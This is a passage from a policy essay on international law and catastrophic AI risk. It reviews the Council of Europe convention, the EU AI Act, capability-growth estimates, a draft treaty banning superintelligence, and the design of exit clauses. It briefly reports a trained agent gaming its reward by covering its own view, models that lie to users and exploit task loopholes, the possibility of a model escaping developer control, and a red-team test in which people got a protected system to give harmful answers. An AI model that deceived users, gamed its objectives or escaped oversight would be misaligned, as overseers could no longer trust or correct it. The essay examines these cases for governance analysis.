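The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim about permanent loss of control, which is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise have values that limit what it would do to gain power.

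An advanced AI's values might be slightly wrong without being dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. He accepts that training can produce odd goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. But many known examples involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons.

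A chatbot's answers are weak evidence of how a system would act on its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. That behaviour is still far from an attempt to control humanity, so Thorstad is right that the leading arguments have not proved their conclusion. However, he does not show that the chance of such an attempt is negligible. His criticism also leaves out deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist asking an AI for help with a pathogen, where the motive comes from the user.

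Other critics accept that AI is harmful but think talk of extinction distracts from harms that already exist. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) lists discriminatory algorithms, opaque decisions, deepfakes, market concentration and privacy abuses. These problems mostly need different rules from extinction risks. For example, a limit on the largest training runs would not stop a bank from using a small, biased model. Diplomats have limited time, but so far they have spent more of it on present harms, which are the main subject of the only binding AI treaty they have adopted.

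### What governments have agreed so far

That treaty is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organization's members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and Portfolio reported in September that nobody else had. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification, so the convention cannot enter into force before January 2027.

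The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed the convention. While deciding whether to ratify a treaty, a signatory does not have to carry it out but must not defeat its purpose. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarizes, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments improve their reputations by signing without having to change their laws.

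The convention would do little against a catastrophe even if it were in force. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to deal with the risks from other companies. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects such exemptions to limit its effect. The convention also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. This is a serious gap, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the model could escape its developer's control, before its release. The most useful clause for extreme risks may be the requirement that states consider a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights.

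The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. If a company uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include help with chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control, so the act addresses catastrophe. The European Commission can fine companies that disobey. But the act is a regional law that does not cover military systems, and a company can avoid it by keeping a model out of the European market.

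In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, through a resolution cited in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The panel summarizes research, and governments and others discuss policy at the Dialogue. Neither can make binding decisions, and the panel's remit excludes military uses. The panel could still help with catastrophic risks, because the duty of prevention becomes stricter when governments accept the evidence of danger, as happened with the climate panel's reports.

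On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord concerns the most dangerous systems, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

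Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These arrangements do not limit what either country may build, but a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one government mistaking an AI system's cyberattack for a deliberate attack by the other.

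So the binding rules cover either present harms or a single market, while the arrangements between the two leading powers bind neither of them.

### How fast law moves and how fast AI moves

METR, an American organization that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

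If the length of the tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If models could do 16-hour tasks at the start of a three-year negotiation, they could do tasks of about 8,000 hours by the end, or roughly four years of full-time work.

| Rules | Start | Effect | Time taken | Doublings in that time at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
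| Convention on early notice of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months | 1.5 |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | Proposal for the AI Act, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 4 months | 13 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Formal work, 2019 | January 2027 at the earliest | More than 7 years | At least 21 |

The last column shows what such delays would mean from now on, not what they would have meant before 2024, when progress was slower. The trend may also stop. METR's tasks are mostly computing work with clear answers, so a model that does well on them may fail at messier jobs, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. METR regards its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and the best models had reached about that level by the spring of 2026.

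Lawmakers had to revise the EU's AI Act during drafting because the technology changed. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use, such as recruitment or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules after such models became widespread.

The Chernobyl convention only requires states to share information. Agreement on costly limits will probably take much longer than agreement on that convention did. *Beyond a piecemeal approach* considers starting with a framework convention on AI, but if that treaty contained no limits, companies could develop AI for several more years before a later protocol added them.

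### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft agreement would stop governments and companies from building it for as long as the danger lasts, possibly for decades.

The draft regulates training, the process in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations used, known as FLOP:

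- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site and may use only listed methods.
- Below 10²², no approval is necessary.

The ban on extra training of existing models starts at 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover new models on a scale companies have already passed. People could still use existing models.

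Inspectors can check these limits because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and put any group more powerful than 16 H100s under supervision. Sixteen H100s, which are made by the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, which is realistic for training, a hidden group of 16 would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But it could reach 10²² in about two weeks, so the lower limit would be much easier to evade.

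Better AI methods would weaken the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or easier to train, or would make cheating harder to detect. Governments would interview researchers, track their employment and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

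The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft and the hardest to enforce. A data centre uses a lot of electricity, but a few people with a new idea may need only ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that such small projects would be difficult to find. They argue that without the ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which might be impossible and would be worse for privacy.

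The draft agreement deals well with the slowness of treaties. A technical body could change the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. The parties would also review the whole agreement every three years.

### Power and the use of force

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Either country could veto any decision, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone else. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule gives developing countries much more influence.

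The vetoes weaken enforcement. A surprise inspection would need the agreement of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and forbidding them to hide their activities. Those services might find a huge data centre but could miss a small research group on a military base.

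The draft treaty would let states respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes if a country or company seemed to be building superintelligence. It bases this on the right of self-defence and applies it even to states that never joined. This would conflict with existing law. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may respond to an imminent attack, but most of their interpretations would not cover a research programme that might produce a dangerous machine in two years. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state outside it, and the Charter prevails over conflicting agreements. The UN Security Council could authorize force if no permanent member vetoed it.

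Threatening force could also cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, because the suspected country might have nuclear weapons.

### Feasibility and lost benefits

The draft's greatest difficulty is that neither great power wants it. Scher and colleagues concede this and suggest starting by sharing information and taking steps to build trust. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without controlling everyone else, another competitor might catch up in a couple of years. Each government therefore has little reason to stop unless it can rely on the others to stop too.

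Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and some of that history supports the sceptics. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. The AI draft avoids this objection from China by giving it equal power, but India or Brazil could object that the draft preserves the dominance of both countries. The World Internet Conference, an organization based in China, instead proposes a system centred on the United Nations. That would seem fairer to smaller states, but it would probably make decisions more slowly.

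Critics of the nuclear comparison also point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful throughout the economy, and that private companies lead its development. But Hatz notes that governments seriously considered radical plans for a few years after the atomic bomb appeared. If the first AI disaster is survivable, it might create a similar opportunity. A draft prepared beforehand would then save time, which is a good reason to write one now.

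Another objection is that the draft could help authoritarian governments by concentrating computers and surveilling researchers. The draft replies that superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is close. If it is a century away, the surveillance would still begin now and might bring no benefit.

A halt would also postpone medicines and economic growth. If unrestricted AI would raise growth from 2% to 4% a year, a ten-year halt would leave the economy about 18% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The draft reduces the loss by permitting specialized systems, such as those for medicine and self-driving cars.

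### When the limits should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states would leave or relax such an agreement. Finke assumes a limit on computing power, signed by China and the NATO countries and enforced mainly by each state's reputation. He surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded.

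His proposal has four parts:

- The limits apply for five years.
- During that time, a new organization proposes the safety conditions for relaxing them.
- If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the limits by two years or end them.
- In extraordinary circumstances, a state may withdraw on four months' notice.

This reverses the order governments followed on ozone, where they adopted a framework first and limits later. Finke thinks AI is advancing too fast for that, so states should set limits first and use the delay to decide what would make further development safe.

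The conditions for lifting a limit are hard to write because companies would have a strong financial interest in appearing to meet them. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the original test had been the condition for lifting a limit, governments might have lifted it too early. If the condition were based on the number of accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose. A panel of experts could take account of such tricks, but governments might not accept its judgment.

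The five-year term is the weakest part of the plan. A state that wanted the limits to end would only have to reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Companies could prepare for the expiry date and begin large training runs the next day. It would be safer to keep the limits in force until the parties agreed to relax them, but Finke fears that states with no clear way out would break the agreement or never join it.

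Finke chose four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre had taken about that long. A party could therefore withdraw in time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. But the other parties would have only four months to persuade a departing state to stay, and it could spend those months preparing its chips. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to build advanced AI had joined.

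He suggests that without such a clause, a state might argue that an outsider's progress was a fundamental change of circumstances. That argument would probably fail, because anyone negotiating this agreement would foresee that outsiders might catch up.

### Which legal concepts reach AI

Existing law can require governments to investigate AI risks, but it sets no common limit on what companies may build. The table is based on the assumption that the danger is plausible enough to trigger the duty of due diligence.

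| Legal concept | Position on AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of prevention | Probably applies already | A state must investigate plausible threats to other states, but lawyers still dispute how far the duty extends beyond the environment |
| Precaution | Applies as a guide | It raises the standard of care but does not by itself forbid a system |
| Right to life | Applies in part | States must regulate dangerous activities, but a complainant has to show a real danger |
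| Regard for future generations | Applies as a guide | It affects how states carry out other duties |
| Responsibility for failing to regulate a company | Applies already | A claimant still needs a court with jurisdiction |
| Limits on training and research | Need new law | No treaty sets them |
| Inspection of chips and laboratories | Needs new law | States must consent to international inspectors |
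| Limits that a technical body can change quickly | Need new law | States must agree in advance to accept the changes |
| Yearly charges for creating a risk | Need new law | Ordinary reparation requires damage |
| A customary ban based on state practice | Fails for now | The leading states are building the technology |
| Compensation after extinction | Fails | Nobody would remain to pay or receive it |
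| Self-defence against a training run | Fails in most cases | A training run is not an armed attack |
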